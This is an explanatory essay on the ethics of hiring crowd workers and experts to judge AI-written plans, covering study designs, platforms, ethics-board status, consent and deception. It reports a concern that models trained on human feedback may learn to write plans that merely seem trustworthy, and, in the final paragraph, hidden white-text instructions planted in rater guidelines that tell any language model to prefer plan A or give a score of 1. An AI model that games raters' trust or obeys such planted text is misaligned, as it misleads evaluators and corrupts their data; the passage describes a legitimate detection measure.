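# The ethics of recruiting crowd workers to judge AI-generated plans: consent, pay and technical qualifications

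## What raters of AI-generated plans are asked to do

Companies that build AI systems, and academics who study them, pay people called raters to judge what the systems write. Some raters are lawyers or programmers on contract. Many are crowd workers, who find short paid tasks through a website and may judge AI output and fill in a psychology questionnaire on the same day. The ethics of recruiting raters concerns what the people who commission the work owe the raters and anyone who later relies on the results.

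Raters are often asked to judge a plan, which is a sequence of steps, written by an AI system, that a person or a machine could follow towards a stated goal. The goal might be to spend a week in Japan, complete a robot's delivery round or build a new piece of software. Plans are hard to judge because raters usually read them before anyone has carried them out, and a single bad step can make a plan fail even if the rest reads well.

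A preference study collects raters' choices between AI outputs, either to evaluate a model or to train one. A developer can rank two versions of a model by counting how often raters choose each version's plans. A research group may only want support for a claim in a paper, such as that users prefer the plans its method produces. Developers also use the choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which output raters would prefer, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Through this training, any quirk of the raters can end up in a product's behaviour.

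### Accepting or rejecting one plan

In the simplest form of the task, a rater sees a single plan and judges it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, recruited 30 raters through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. The plans were for a toy problem in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Each rater saw eight plans, two from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always correct. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of these planners' plans to be correct. One of the three gave only a plan, another added an explanation written by the researchers, and the third rewrote the plan from a step the rater picked. Raters accepted or rejected each plan and scored their trust in each planner from 1 to 7. Their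 bonus depended on how many plans they judged correctly.

Correctness mattered most for trust. Before learning whether a plan worked, raters gave the search program an average trust score of 5.68 and the basic GPT-4o planner 3.97. They correctly judged an average of 1.76 of 2 plans from the search program and 1.52 of 2 from basic GPT-4o, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Explanations significantly raised GPT-4o's figure to 1.76. Rewriting lowered it to 1.38 and slightly raised trust, but neither change was significant.

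The accuracy figures are somewhat suspect. A rater who accepted every plan would have scored a perfect 2 on the search program and 1 on each of the others, so the first gap may partly reflect raters' readiness to accept plans. In the explanation session, raters judged each plan after reading a text that told them whether it was right or wrong, so it is more surprising that they still got about one verdict in eight wrong than that they did well.

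Based on the rewriting result, Chen and colleagues warn that language models may learn to produce plans that people find trustworthy instead of plans that work, because developers tune most models on human feedback. A study with thirty raters and a ball-carrying robot cannot establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to care how raters judge plans.

### Choosing between two plans

In the second form, the rater sees one goal and two plans and picks the better plan. Planorama, a study of people's preferences between plans, collected judgements this way. Sometimes the rater must also give reasons. Prolific, for example, runs a skill test in which people choose the best of several AI responses and justify the choice against a set of criteria (*Participants skilled at AI tasks*).

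Choosing between two plans is easier than judging whether either would work, but it provides less information. If both plans are hopeless, the rater still picks one, and that plan is recorded as the winner.

Comparisons between pairs of plans are well suited to training reward models. The usual method gives each plan a score *s* and sets the probability that a rater picks plan A over plan B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))). This probability is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A's score is one point higher. The developer adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula does not account for who the rater is or why they chose a plan, so a choice based on a programmer's considered objection to one step counts as much as one based on another rater's preference for short sentences.

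Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that whether it matters who the raters are depends on the task. Some labelling tasks, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, have one right answer, so disagreement is error. Others require raters to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so reasonable people will differ, and researchers should record the differences instead of averaging them away. They also argue that where end users need to agree with a model's decisions, the training and evaluation data should represent those users' preferences.

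Judging plans can involve both matters of fact and matters of judgement. A machine can check whether the robot delivers the balls, but whether a cautious plan for a software project beats a fast one depends partly on the reader's wants and past experience. A researcher can force agreement by writing stricter instructions, but Kraus and Kroll retell a story as a caution against this. UCLA researchers trying to get labellers of television violence to agree ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

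### Editing a plan and supervising it

The third form gives the rater some control. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had an AI assistant draft plans for six everyday jobs, including paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and arranging a television repair. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. One group of raters could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A second group could supervise the assistant as it carried out the plan in a simulation, approving each action, sending it back with comments or specifying a different one. A third group did both and a fourth did neither, which let the researchers separate the effects of editing and supervising. All raters said whether they trusted the plan and, afterwards, the outcome. The researchers recruited 347 people on Prolific and kept 248 for analysis. They dropped anyone who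 failed an attention check (an item with a known answer, meant to catch raters who are not reading), along with four people who had produced too many poor plans.

Averaged over all six tasks, neither editing the plans nor supervising the assistant significantly increased correct outcomes. Editing helped when a plan had an obvious fault. One draft put two currency transactions in a single step, so the assistant missed one of them, and raters who could edit improved that plan somewhat. But they made all three of the sound plans worse on average. Supervision clearly helped on one task, the trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate on that task rose from about 5 percent to about 23 percent.

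He and colleagues counted how often raters trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the job and the group, 75 to 97 percent of raters correctly trusted the sound plans, but only 3 to 27 percent correctly distrusted the flawed ones. The overall average was 0.50, the same score a rater would get by trusting all six plans without reading them. Raters who could edit the plans did no better, and they reported more mental effort and frustration.

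The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rate doesn't represent current models. The raters' behaviour is harder to dismiss, because better models will presumably make fewer mistakes but may make them in plans that look even more plausible.

### How a platform finds raters

Both studies recruited raters through a platform, a website that connects researchers with workers. The researcher typically builds the task elsewhere (Chen and colleagues used the survey tool Qualtrics) and posts it on the platform with a reward, the number of places available and an estimated completion time. Eligible workers see the listing and claim a place.

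Researchers choose who is eligible by applying filters, which show a study only to workers whose profiles match, for example those who say they studied computer science. Prolific offers several hundred filters. Workers supply most of the answers in their profiles themselves, although the company verifies age and country of residence. Workers have to answer only those two questions, so a filter on field of study hides the task from any computer scientist who left that question blank. Workers cannot see which filters a researcher has applied.

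One common filter, the approval rate, uses a worker's record instead of a profile answer. It is the proportion of past submissions that researchers approved rather than rejected. He et al. required a rate above 90 percent and at least 40 successful submissions. A worker with 40 approvals and five rejections has a rate of about 89 percent and would not have qualified.

If a researcher doesn't respond to a submission within 21 days, Prolific approves it automatically. Prolific also calculates a maximum time from the researcher's estimate of how long the task will take. A worker who exceeds it may time out and by default receives no pay. This is hard on careful raters when the estimate was too low, and Prolific asks researchers to manually approve timed-out submissions from workers who clearly worked in good faith. Workers can also "return" a submission, withdrawing it and giving up the pay.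 Prolific tells researchers to request a return rather than reject the submission when a worker had a technical problem or turned out not to match the study's filters.

A researcher who rejects a worker's submission pays nothing for it and lowers the worker's approval rate, which can shut the worker out of other people's studies. Prolific warns in *Who should I reject?* that it removes workers who collect too many rejections. It allows researchers to reject work for gibberish answers or repeated failures on attention checks, but not for a low score on the researcher's own accuracy measure. A lab that dislikes a rater's verdicts on its plans may therefore leave them out of the analysis, but it still has to pay for them.

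Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known platform and one that readers will meet in older papers, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Researchers had until October 30 to approve or reject pending work. The platform opened in 2005 and paid people a few cents at a time for jobs such as labelling images. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46 percent of the platform's workers were using AI models to do their tasks. This could badly contaminate a preference study, because the researcher may be paying for one AI system's rating of another's output.

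### Specialist vendors

Much of the demand has moved to firms that sell access to professionals. One of the largest is Mercor, a $10 billion Silicon Valley company that recruits experts to review AI-written work and evaluate model responses, at advertised rates of $100 an hour or more (Malone, 2026, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*).

Working for a vendor is more like having a job than answering a survey, though legally it is not employment. Mercor engages everyone as an independent contractor and will not convert a contract into a permanent post. Applicants may face an AI interview or a quiz, then a background check, and a project can cap their weekly hours. Raters must install time-tracking software, and the company reviews the logs before it pays. It also treats prompts and project materials as confidential, so a rater with doubts about a task cannot show it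 to a friend. Contractors depend on one company for a whole project, whereas a crowd worker on Prolific risks losing the pay for one submission. Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of these contractors for The Verge, and Longreads summarises the work described in his feature as low-paying, precarious and exploitative. That seems inconsistent with the advertised rates, but both accounts may be accurate if the hours are few or unpredictable.

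Platforms and vendors have also become harder to tell apart. Prolific now sells access to programmers whose skills it has verified. Its *The right expertise, when your project needs it* reports 764 studies aimed at coders in twelve months. Prolific lists code review among the tasks for its verified experts, with higher recommended pay. Researchers who need software plans judged can therefore choose among the general crowd, a tested subset of it and contracted professionals.

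### An example in round numbers

Take an invented lab with 100 pairs of AI-written plans for software projects. It wants three judgements on each pair, an odd number so that one plan always wins a majority. Reading both plans and choosing takes a median of 20 minutes. That comes to 300 judgements and about 100 hours of work, which the lab divides among 50 raters: six judgements each, or roughly two hours. (The "about" matters. Total time depends on the mean, and a few slow readers usually pull the mean above the median, so 100 hours is probably a little low.)

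Before posting the task, the lab has to decide what the 50 raters must be told. Someone's willingness to take part could depend on whether their choices will be reported in a paper or used to train a commercial model, even though the task is the same. The lab must also decide how much to pay for two hours of close reading, and whether those hours include time spent on instructions or a failed screening test. Finally, it must decide whom it may exclude. Admitting only programmers might catch more of the faulty plans, but it would also leave out the views of people who cannot code and would have to use the plans.

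## Deciding whether the raters are research subjects

An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board (IRB), is a committee that reviews research on people. Whether the invented lab has to submit its study to one depends on whether its 50 raters are research subjects or hired labour. A board can make researchers change how they treat their subjects, while hired raters have to rely on their contract, the platform's rules and whatever labour law covers them. Researchers disagree about which group most raters belong to, and so do ethics boards.

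### What the Common Rule covers

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation on research with people. The government's online text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that should hold beyond the case at hand. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Interaction includes any communication, so posting a task on Prolific and collecting the answers counts. People also become subjects when a researcher obtains or uses private information that could readily identify them.

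In some studies of plans, the raters clearly fit the definition of research subjects. Chen and colleagues measured how much raters trusted different planners, and He and colleagues counted how often raters trusted flawed plans. Both teams wanted to learn how people judge plans, so the information they collected was about the raters.

Collecting choices to train a reward model for a commercial product usually doesn't count as research under the Common Rule, because the company wants to improve its product rather than produce generalizable knowledge. Its engineers may still be doing research if, for instance, they test whether a new way of collecting choices works better in general, even if they never publish the results. But the Common Rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it. A company with no such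 tie has no duty under the rule, even if its work is research.

It is difficult to decide whether raters are research subjects when their answers are used to score a model. Suppose a university group asks raters which of two plans is better and reports that they preferred the new model's plan in 60 percent of comparisons. This is research, and the group interacted with the raters and used their answers, but those answers might be information about the plans, about the raters or about both. This kind of work is also the most common. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) found that 70 percent of the papers using crowd workers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences, had them evaluate something.

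### Information about raters and information from them

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that many raters are not research subjects. A crowd worker who labels the parts of speech in a sentence gives researchers information about the sentence, not about the worker. Researchers often do this labelling themselves when there is little of it, and nobody considers them research subjects when they do, so crowd workers who do the same task should not be considered subjects either.

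That step shows only that the researcher and the crowd worker are either both subjects or both part of the research team. Kaushik and colleagues place both on the research team for two further reasons. The labels help build a study's tools and are not the evidence it examines. And if merely supplying information made someone a subject, every laboratory assistant who passed data to a colleague would be one. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers run human evaluations of long texts, fits this reasoning. The researchers and some trained collaborators coded the papers themselves and concluded that their work needed no ethics review.

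The argument is convincing when raters check facts, such as whether a plan books a flight for the wrong date, because a researcher could do the same check. It is weaker when raters state preferences, because a researcher's own taste is not evidence that users prefer plan A. A lab that needs raters to represent a wider group is studying that group, which Kaushik and colleagues consider a clear case of human subjects research. If applied consistently, their test would classify the raters in many preference studies as human subjects.

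Ethics boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research, so the same raters could be research subjects at one institution and only workers at another. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which said that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not be human subjects research, because the questions are about a product. Loyola University's board counted any project that surveys people and publishes the data as human subjects research.

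*Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that the definition itself is inadequate. Its drafters had medical and later behavioural research in mind and did not foresee websites where researchers hire strangers by the task. A rater's scores can reflect personal values and beliefs, and a platform may record how long each answer took. The paper rates the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for objective labelling, medium for evaluation tasks and high for writing. Even an "anonymous" worker number can identify someone. Mechanical Turk used the same number for a worker's account elsewhere on Amazon, so a web search could find that person's product reviews.

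They also point out that a task can put workers at risk without making them research subjects. Most plans are harmless to read, but a lab testing whether a model will help with a poisoning might ask raters to judge dozens of poisoning plans. If the raters only check whether the steps would work, the lab is collecting information about the plans rather than the raters. Their task could therefore go without ethics review, while a mild questionnaire about trust would receive it.

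Kaushik and colleagues probably read the definition correctly. They accept that people outside it can come to harm, and would protect them through employment law and workplace safety rules. That would be a good answer for employees, but crowd workers often lack the protection of an employment contract, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt note, so these safeguards are largely missing.

### How splitting a study avoids review

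Kaushik and colleagues use published work to illustrate another loophole in the definition. Several teams paid crowd workers to write questions and answers, trained models on the results and released the data with an anonymous number for each worker. Geva and colleagues then used the released data to study the workers. They found that models trained on one set of workers' questions did worse on questions from other workers, and they trained a model to guess which worker had written a text. The first teams did not analyse the workers, and Geva's team never interacted with them, so perhaps neither kind of study needed review, although a single team doing both would have needed it.

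The same could happen with plans. A lab could release its raters' 300 choices with each rater's ID number, reading times and programming experience, and a second group could use the data to show that programmers prefer shorter plans. Removing names protects the raters from some misuse of the data, but no board would have checked how the first lab treated them.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the definition, so that a team planning to publish such data would need approval before collecting it. The eCFR text current to June 4, 2026 still has only "uses, studies, or analyzes". The change also would not stop a team from splitting its work into two applications, collecting all the data under the first and analysing anonymised data about the workers under the second. To address this, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review related studies together. They acknowledge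 that this is difficult in machine learning because researchers often think of their questions after seeing the data.

### What exemption means and who decides

"Exempt" research is still research on human subjects, but it fits a low-risk category that the rule frees from most of its requirements. A study that only asks people to compare plans will often fit the category for surveys and interviews if it meets one of three conditions: the researcher records the answers so that nobody can readily identify the raters, disclosing the answers would not put the raters at legal risk or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation, or a board conducts a limited review of the privacy arrangements. A failed coding test stored under a professional programmer's name could damage that person's job prospects if disclosed, so a lab that tests skill would do better to keep names out of its records.

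A second exemption covers "benign behavioral interventions", which could include adding explanations to some plans and not others. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand, the intervention must be brief and harmless, and similar privacy conditions apply. Whether two hours of reading plans is brief is a matter of judgement. A lab that deceives raters, for example by telling them a person wrote a plan when a model did, loses this exemption unless the raters agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

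Both Shmueli and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues write that researchers cannot declare their own work exempt. Universities may well insist on this, but as a statement of federal law it is too strong. According to HHS, the US health department, the regulations do not specify who decides, and nobody besides the researcher has to take part. The department does recommend against letting researchers decide alone, because they have an interest in the answer. (Its guidance cites an older version of the rule, but the current text names no general decider either.)

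This matters for the complaint that review adds delay without protection. Shmueli and colleagues want more attention to risk, but they also worry that requiring approval for all crowd work would have a "chilling effect" on universities and give companies an advantage. A full board meeting would probably add little protection for raters doing harmless comparisons of plans. SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department, says in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that the exemption for benign interventions exists for that reason.

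But getting an exemption does not have to take long. HHS describes a system in which a researcher answers yes-or-no questions on a checklist or web form, files it and starts work immediately. An institution that makes low-risk studies wait for weeks has chosen a slower procedure than federal law requires. Even with a short form, the lab has to write down what it will store about its raters, and someone else can check that record.

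It is harder to tell whether review makes raters better off, and Shmueli and colleagues concede that it is difficult to assess how effective boards are. Full review also has a gap that matters for AI, because under the Common Rule boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. A board that follows the rule would probably not consider that question.

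### Companies with no duty to seek review

Some companies have set up their own ethics reviews. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, cites its Institutional Review Committee, established in 2019, and an ethics review programme that Microsoft Research started in 2013. He recommends that reviewers be outside the research team and have no financial interest in the results. A panel of employees can easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet if the company will sell the model that the raters help to train.

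Review also works poorly if raters are afraid to complain. McKee warns that companies may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, whose legal language could deter them from reporting a risk even when the agreement allows them to. Mercor's contractors work under similar confidentiality terms. A company that wants its review to catch problems should give raters a contact outside the project team and tell them plainly that they may use it.

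### What published papers disclose

Several researchers have counted how often papers mention ethics review. The table covers papers that involved crowd workers or other human participants and gives the share that reported each item.

| Papers | Counted by | Number | Ethics review | Consent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three language-processing conferences, 2015–2020 | Shmueli and colleagues | 703 | 2% | not counted | 17% |
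| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 143 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 128 | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 275 | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| CHI (human-computer interaction), 2022 | Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 66 | 42% | 41% | 74% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | Hawkins and Mittelstadt | 268 | 72% | 72% | 65% |
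| NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | McKee | 838 with AAAI | 54% | 44% | 34% |
| AAAI (a general AI conference), 2021–2023 | McKee | 838 with NeurIPS | 10% | 3% | 20% |

Psychologists mostly study behaviour, while AI researchers mostly ask for evaluations, so some of the gap between the fields may reflect different views of who counts as a subject. Hawkins and Mittelstadt therefore looked separately at papers that studied crowd workers' own behaviour. Of these, 73 percent in psychology mentioned ethics review, compared with 10 of 22 at NeurIPS and none of nine at ICLR. The AI samples are tiny, but these workers are research subjects under any definition, so disagreement over the term does not excuse a paper for failing to mention review.

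The two sets of NeurIPS figures differ widely. For 2021, Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that 19 percent of papers reported ethics review. They searched for keywords, read the matches and kept only studies that used crowd workers. McKee used a language model to analyze all 9,556 papers from the two conferences, included volunteers and user studies, and made only spot checks by hand. The model may also have misclassified standard checklist wording as a disclosure. McKee's 54 percent is best treated as a rough estimate.

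Newer audits suggest that the gaps persist. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) found that language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 often leave out raters' pay, demographics and training. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of work on hate speech, found 14 papers that reported approval or exemption and 27 more that discussed ethics without saying whether anyone had reviewed the study. Hate speech can distress the people who label it, yet only nine papers discussed the well-being of raters, participants or researchers. Visualisation researchers checked papers from their field's main conference in 2024 and 2025 and called the result *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026). The title is provocative, but a missing statement can evidently cause problems for researchers as well as raters.

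These counts show that readers often cannot tell whether a study was reviewed. They do not measure how many studies went without review, because researchers may obtain approval and not mention it.

### What conferences ask authors to report

NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that the share of NeurIPS crowd-work papers disclosing pay rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 54 percent in 2021, while the share mentioning ethics review rose only from 18 to 19 percent. The checklist's wording may explain part of the difference, because authors had to say whether they gave an hourly wage but had to link to board approvals only "if applicable". Anyone who regarded raters as labour rather than research subjects could skip the question about approvals.

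The current wording, which *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reproduces, leaves less room for this. Authors must say whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks to them, and whether a board or its equivalent gave approval. They may answer "not applicable" only if the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects. NeurIPS still leaves it to the authors' country and institution to decide whether they needed approval. (It also has a minimum-wage rule.)

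The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing conferences, has a longer form, printed in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025). Authors must say whether they reported:

- the full instructions and any warnings about risk
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live
- how they obtained consent
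- whether an ethics board approved the study or found it exempt
- the raters' basic demographics and location

Conferences also disagree about whether annotators are human subjects. ICLR's code, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt quote it, lists annotators among the human subjects for whom authors should consider approval. According to McKee, the ACL form treats annotators and human subjects as separate groups.

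Three papers from 2026 show how differently researchers handle similar work. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, raters scored AI advice on fictional problems, and a departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University approved the study. For *PRISM*, members of a related lab did the rating during their normal paid hours, without separate review. That fits the view of raters as part of the research team, though staff may find it hard to refuse such a request. For *MedFabric*, the researchers paid three outside raters with biomedical training and sought no review, because they collected almost no personal data and saw no risk. These raters may well have been workers rather than research subjects, since they were judging medical text, but low risk does not determine which they were. Low risk is a reason to expect an exemption from review, and here the researchers were judging the risk of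 their own study.

### A procedure for the lab

Suppose the lab with 100 pairs of software plans belongs to an American university and hopes to publish. Before it posts the task, it can determine in five steps whether the raters are research subjects.

1. **Check which rules apply.** US universities nearly all apply the Common Rule whoever funds the work, according to Shmueli and colleagues. A company may have only an internal panel, and a lab abroad will have its own country's rules.
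2. **Write down every question the data might answer, including later ones.** "Does this plan contain a step that cannot work?" is about the plans. "Which plan would users prefer?" and "Do programmers choose differently from other people?" are about people. If the lab intends to ask even one question of the second kind, it should treat the raters as subjects.
3. **List what it will store and release.** The lab should replace platform IDs with numbers of its own and keep no key linking the two. If it plans to publish reading times or test scores for each rater, it should tell the board, even if it will never analyse them itself.
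4. **File the form.** This lab wants to know whether admitting only programmers changes the result, so its raters are subjects. The study will probably be exempt as a survey. The lab should get that decision in writing, with the category, and report it in the paper.
5. **Go back if the questions change.** A lab that began by checking plans for errors and later wants to compare its raters should ask the board before running the comparison.

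Seeking ethics approval after collecting the data can be expensive. Shmueli and colleagues compared how universities handle requests to use data in research that students first collected for a class. The University of Michigan would consider an application at that point, but Winthrop University would not approve anything retroactively and warned that researchers might have to collect the data again. For this lab, that would mean paying for another 100 hours of rating.

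## Obtaining informed consent

Even if its study is exempt, the lab has to decide what its 50 raters should know before they start. Informed consent requires researchers to disclose the relevant facts, including what the study involves and how they will use the results. Raters have to understand these facts, agree without undue pressure, and be able to leave.

For research that is not exempt, the Common Rule lists what researchers must disclose. According to CITI Program's *Revised Common Rule updates to Informed Consent* (2021), the list begins by requiring researchers to state that the study is research and to describe its purposes, its expected length, what the subject will do and any reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts. Exempt studies don't have to follow the list, but it is still a good checklist for them.

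According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Key Information on Informed Consent Summary*, the current rule also requires researchers, more generally, to give people the information a "reasonable person" would want before deciding, and to begin with a short summary of the key points. The reasonable-person standard suits preference studies because choosing the better of two plans is usually harmless in itself, and most of what a rater might object to happens later, when somebody uses the answers.

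### What the judgements are for

A reasonable rater would want to know who will use the judgements, whether those judgements will train a model, and what the researchers will publish. Researchers are often vague about this. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid crowd workers to compare texts and told them that their anonymous answers would go into a data analysis, which was accurate but would be accurate for almost any study.

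In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta did better, telling specialists who compared AI-written research plans that their feedback would help improve language models as brainstorming partners. But "improve" could mean either training a model or testing one, and the team used the specialists' judgements only to evaluate a finished model. A rater who would help test a model but not train it needs to know which use is planned.

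Labs should tell raters if their answers will be used to train an AI, although researchers have a respectable reason to avoid mentioning it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape an AI system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system norms they wanted it to have. A lab that mentions training may therefore learn how raters think an AI should plan, when it wanted to know which plan they would use themselves. But the same result suggests that people care how their answers are used, so the lab should tell them even if this affects the data.

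If a lab plans to release its data publicly, telling workers "We will not train a model on your answers" is misleading, because any company could download the answers and train on them. The lab can make that promise about its own models, but it has to add that others may use the answers for training.

Claims of anonymity need the same care. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had students judge AI reasoning, and their ethics statement says that they collected no identifying information. Their appendix adds that students typed their names to give consent and supplied an email address for payment, and that the researchers stored both apart from the answers. A consent form should include this fuller account.

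### What warnings achieve

Some plans are unpleasant or dangerous to read. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) opens with a composite story about a worker who accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages to a suicide crisis line. The worker later writes that a warning would have been enough to keep them away. The same could easily happen with a task called "Compare two plans" if one of the goals is self-harm.

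The team interviewed 23 people who design such tasks and found no shared standard for warnings. Designers relied on their own sense of what was upsetting and often learned of harm only from workers' reactions afterwards. Many saw a trade-off between warnings and data quality.

A second study, Qian, Yang and colleagues' *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), held individual design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three platform representatives. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings, while designers often feared that detail would put people off. But a warning is partly meant to put people off, because consent exists to protect their choice to leave. The designers' worry is still fair for a preference study, since the people who leave may judge differently from those who stay. The lab should report how many raters left at the warning instead of leaving out detail to keep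 them.

Neither study was designed to measure whether warnings reduce distress. Qian and colleagues cite research on social media in which some warnings made people more anxious before they saw the content, especially people with experience of trauma. So the main reason to give warnings is to let people decline. Those who accept need another form of protection, such as a button that lets them skip a plan without losing pay.

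A lab must know what is in its plans to write specific warnings. Prolific lets researchers mark a study as sensitive and add keywords, but a rater learns very little from "may contain sensitive content". At the raters' pace, one person could read all 200 of the invented lab's plans in about 33 hours. That person could then warn raters, for instance, that two of the plans describe software for secretly tracking someone's phone.

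A warning is not enough when a plan describes a poisoning that would work. The rater may be willing to read it, but that does not remove the danger to other people. The design-session study concedes that some harmful material should not go to crowd workers at all, and working instructions for killing someone seem a clear example.

### Making sure raters understand

The consent rule reproduced in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)* requires understandable language and enough opportunity to consider whether to take part. The second requirement is difficult to meet on crowd work platforms because places can fill quickly and workers usually claim one before seeing the consent form. By the time they see it, the task timer may already be running. The lab should therefore put the facts most likely to change someone's mind in the task listing.

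Clicking "I agree" is weak evidence of understanding. In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rules of a simple driving game and then dropped 33 of 60 for poor comprehension or inattention. People who fail questions about a game they have just played may well have skimmed the consent form too. Asking raters one question about the most important fact ("Could a company use your answers to train an AI system?") would help. Raters who get it wrong should see the relevant passage of the form again and get another try, because the aim is to inform people, not screen them out.

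The same team also made a more basic mistake in another experiment, on Mechanical Turk, where workers accepted the task without ever seeing the consent form that the ethics board had approved. The researchers reported the error, and the board let them use the data. The analysis covers at least 124 people, but the researchers lost the records of everyone they had filtered out, so they cannot say how many people in total worked without seeing the form.

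The board's decision is defensible because the task was a harmless game, the workers had chosen to accept it, and throwing the data away would have wasted their time and meant recruiting a new group. But a board's permission to use data does not replace the workers' consent. The researchers could have partly repaired the omission by sending the workers the form and offering to delete their answers. Preventing the omission is easier still, since someone outside the team can run through the live study as a worker before it opens.

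### When researchers hide something

Radford University's *Deception in Research* distinguishes deception, in which a researcher gives false information about a key aspect of a study, from incomplete disclosure, in which the researcher withholds information. Many preference studies involve incomplete disclosure, and a few involve deception.

The exemption for benign behavioral interventions allows deception only if raters agree to it in advance. Under the rule, quoted in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions*, researchers must tell raters that they will be unaware of the study's "nature or purposes" or misled about them. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* also applies this condition to withheld information. The wording can be general. Brown University advises researchers to say that they will explain some parts of the study only after it ends.

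SACHRP, the federal advisory committee, reasons that this agreement in advance respects people's autonomy. It does so only partly, because people cannot weigh a fact they have not heard. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) therefore adds limits: the risk must be minimal, the study must have significant value, there must be no honest method that would work, and researchers must not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. The last limit is the most useful test for the lab. Raters can agree in advance not to be told things they would not have minded, but the lab cannot use that agreement to hide that a company will train a product on their answers, because some people would have refused.

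A lab can easily justify hiding which model wrote which plan, because raters who know may judge the brand instead of the plan. The lab can do this honestly by telling raters, "We will not tell you which system wrote which plan." It should still name the companies involved, because a rater might object to helping one of them.

The lab can disclose attention checks just as easily, by saying that some questions test whether people are reading without saying which ones. Lim and colleagues edited errors into some of the AI reasoning they showed students, then asked which step, if any, was wrong. A lab that does this with plans can tell workers that some contain errors, including errors it added, without saying which.

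Swapped labels are harder to justify. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, workers chose between a human-written text and an AI-written one. Some saw no labels, some saw true ones, and some saw the "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" labels swapped. For rephrased encyclopedia introductions, workers chose the human text 48.8 percent of the time without labels, 64.8 percent with true labels and 31.6 percent with swapped ones. The study ran as an exempt benign behavioral intervention.

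The researchers defend the false labels as brief, harmless, necessary and outweighed by the value of the results. The claim of necessity has some merit. With true labels alone, a sceptic could say that the word "AI" merely prompted people to notice real faults in the AI text. Swapping the labels rules that out, because people rated the AI text more highly when it carried the human label.

But none of these points meets the regulation's condition, and the paper's main text mentions neither an advance agreement to be misled nor a correction afterwards. Perhaps the false labels counted as statements about the texts and not about "the nature or purposes of the research". That reading is strained because the study is about the effect of labels. A line such as "some information may be inaccurate until the end" would have been easy to add. It might have made workers slightly more suspicious of the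 labels, but an effect this large would probably have remained.

Correcting false labels after the study matters more when raters judge plans, because a rater who believes that a human expert wrote a plan for paying off debt may follow it. At the end, the lab should tell raters who or what wrote each plan and let them withdraw their answers. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* requires the option to withdraw answers in some cases.

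After catching a rater using a language model in a pilot for Meta's study, Goel and colleagues added hidden instructions for software to their guidelines. The instructions were in white text, so people reading the page wouldn't see them, but anyone who pasted the page into a chatbot would include them. One asked for the phrase "light-weight to create" in the written justification. Others told any language model to prefer plan A, or to give a score of 1 now and then. The team also added warnings to raters against using language models, saying it would easily detect such use and remove the answers.

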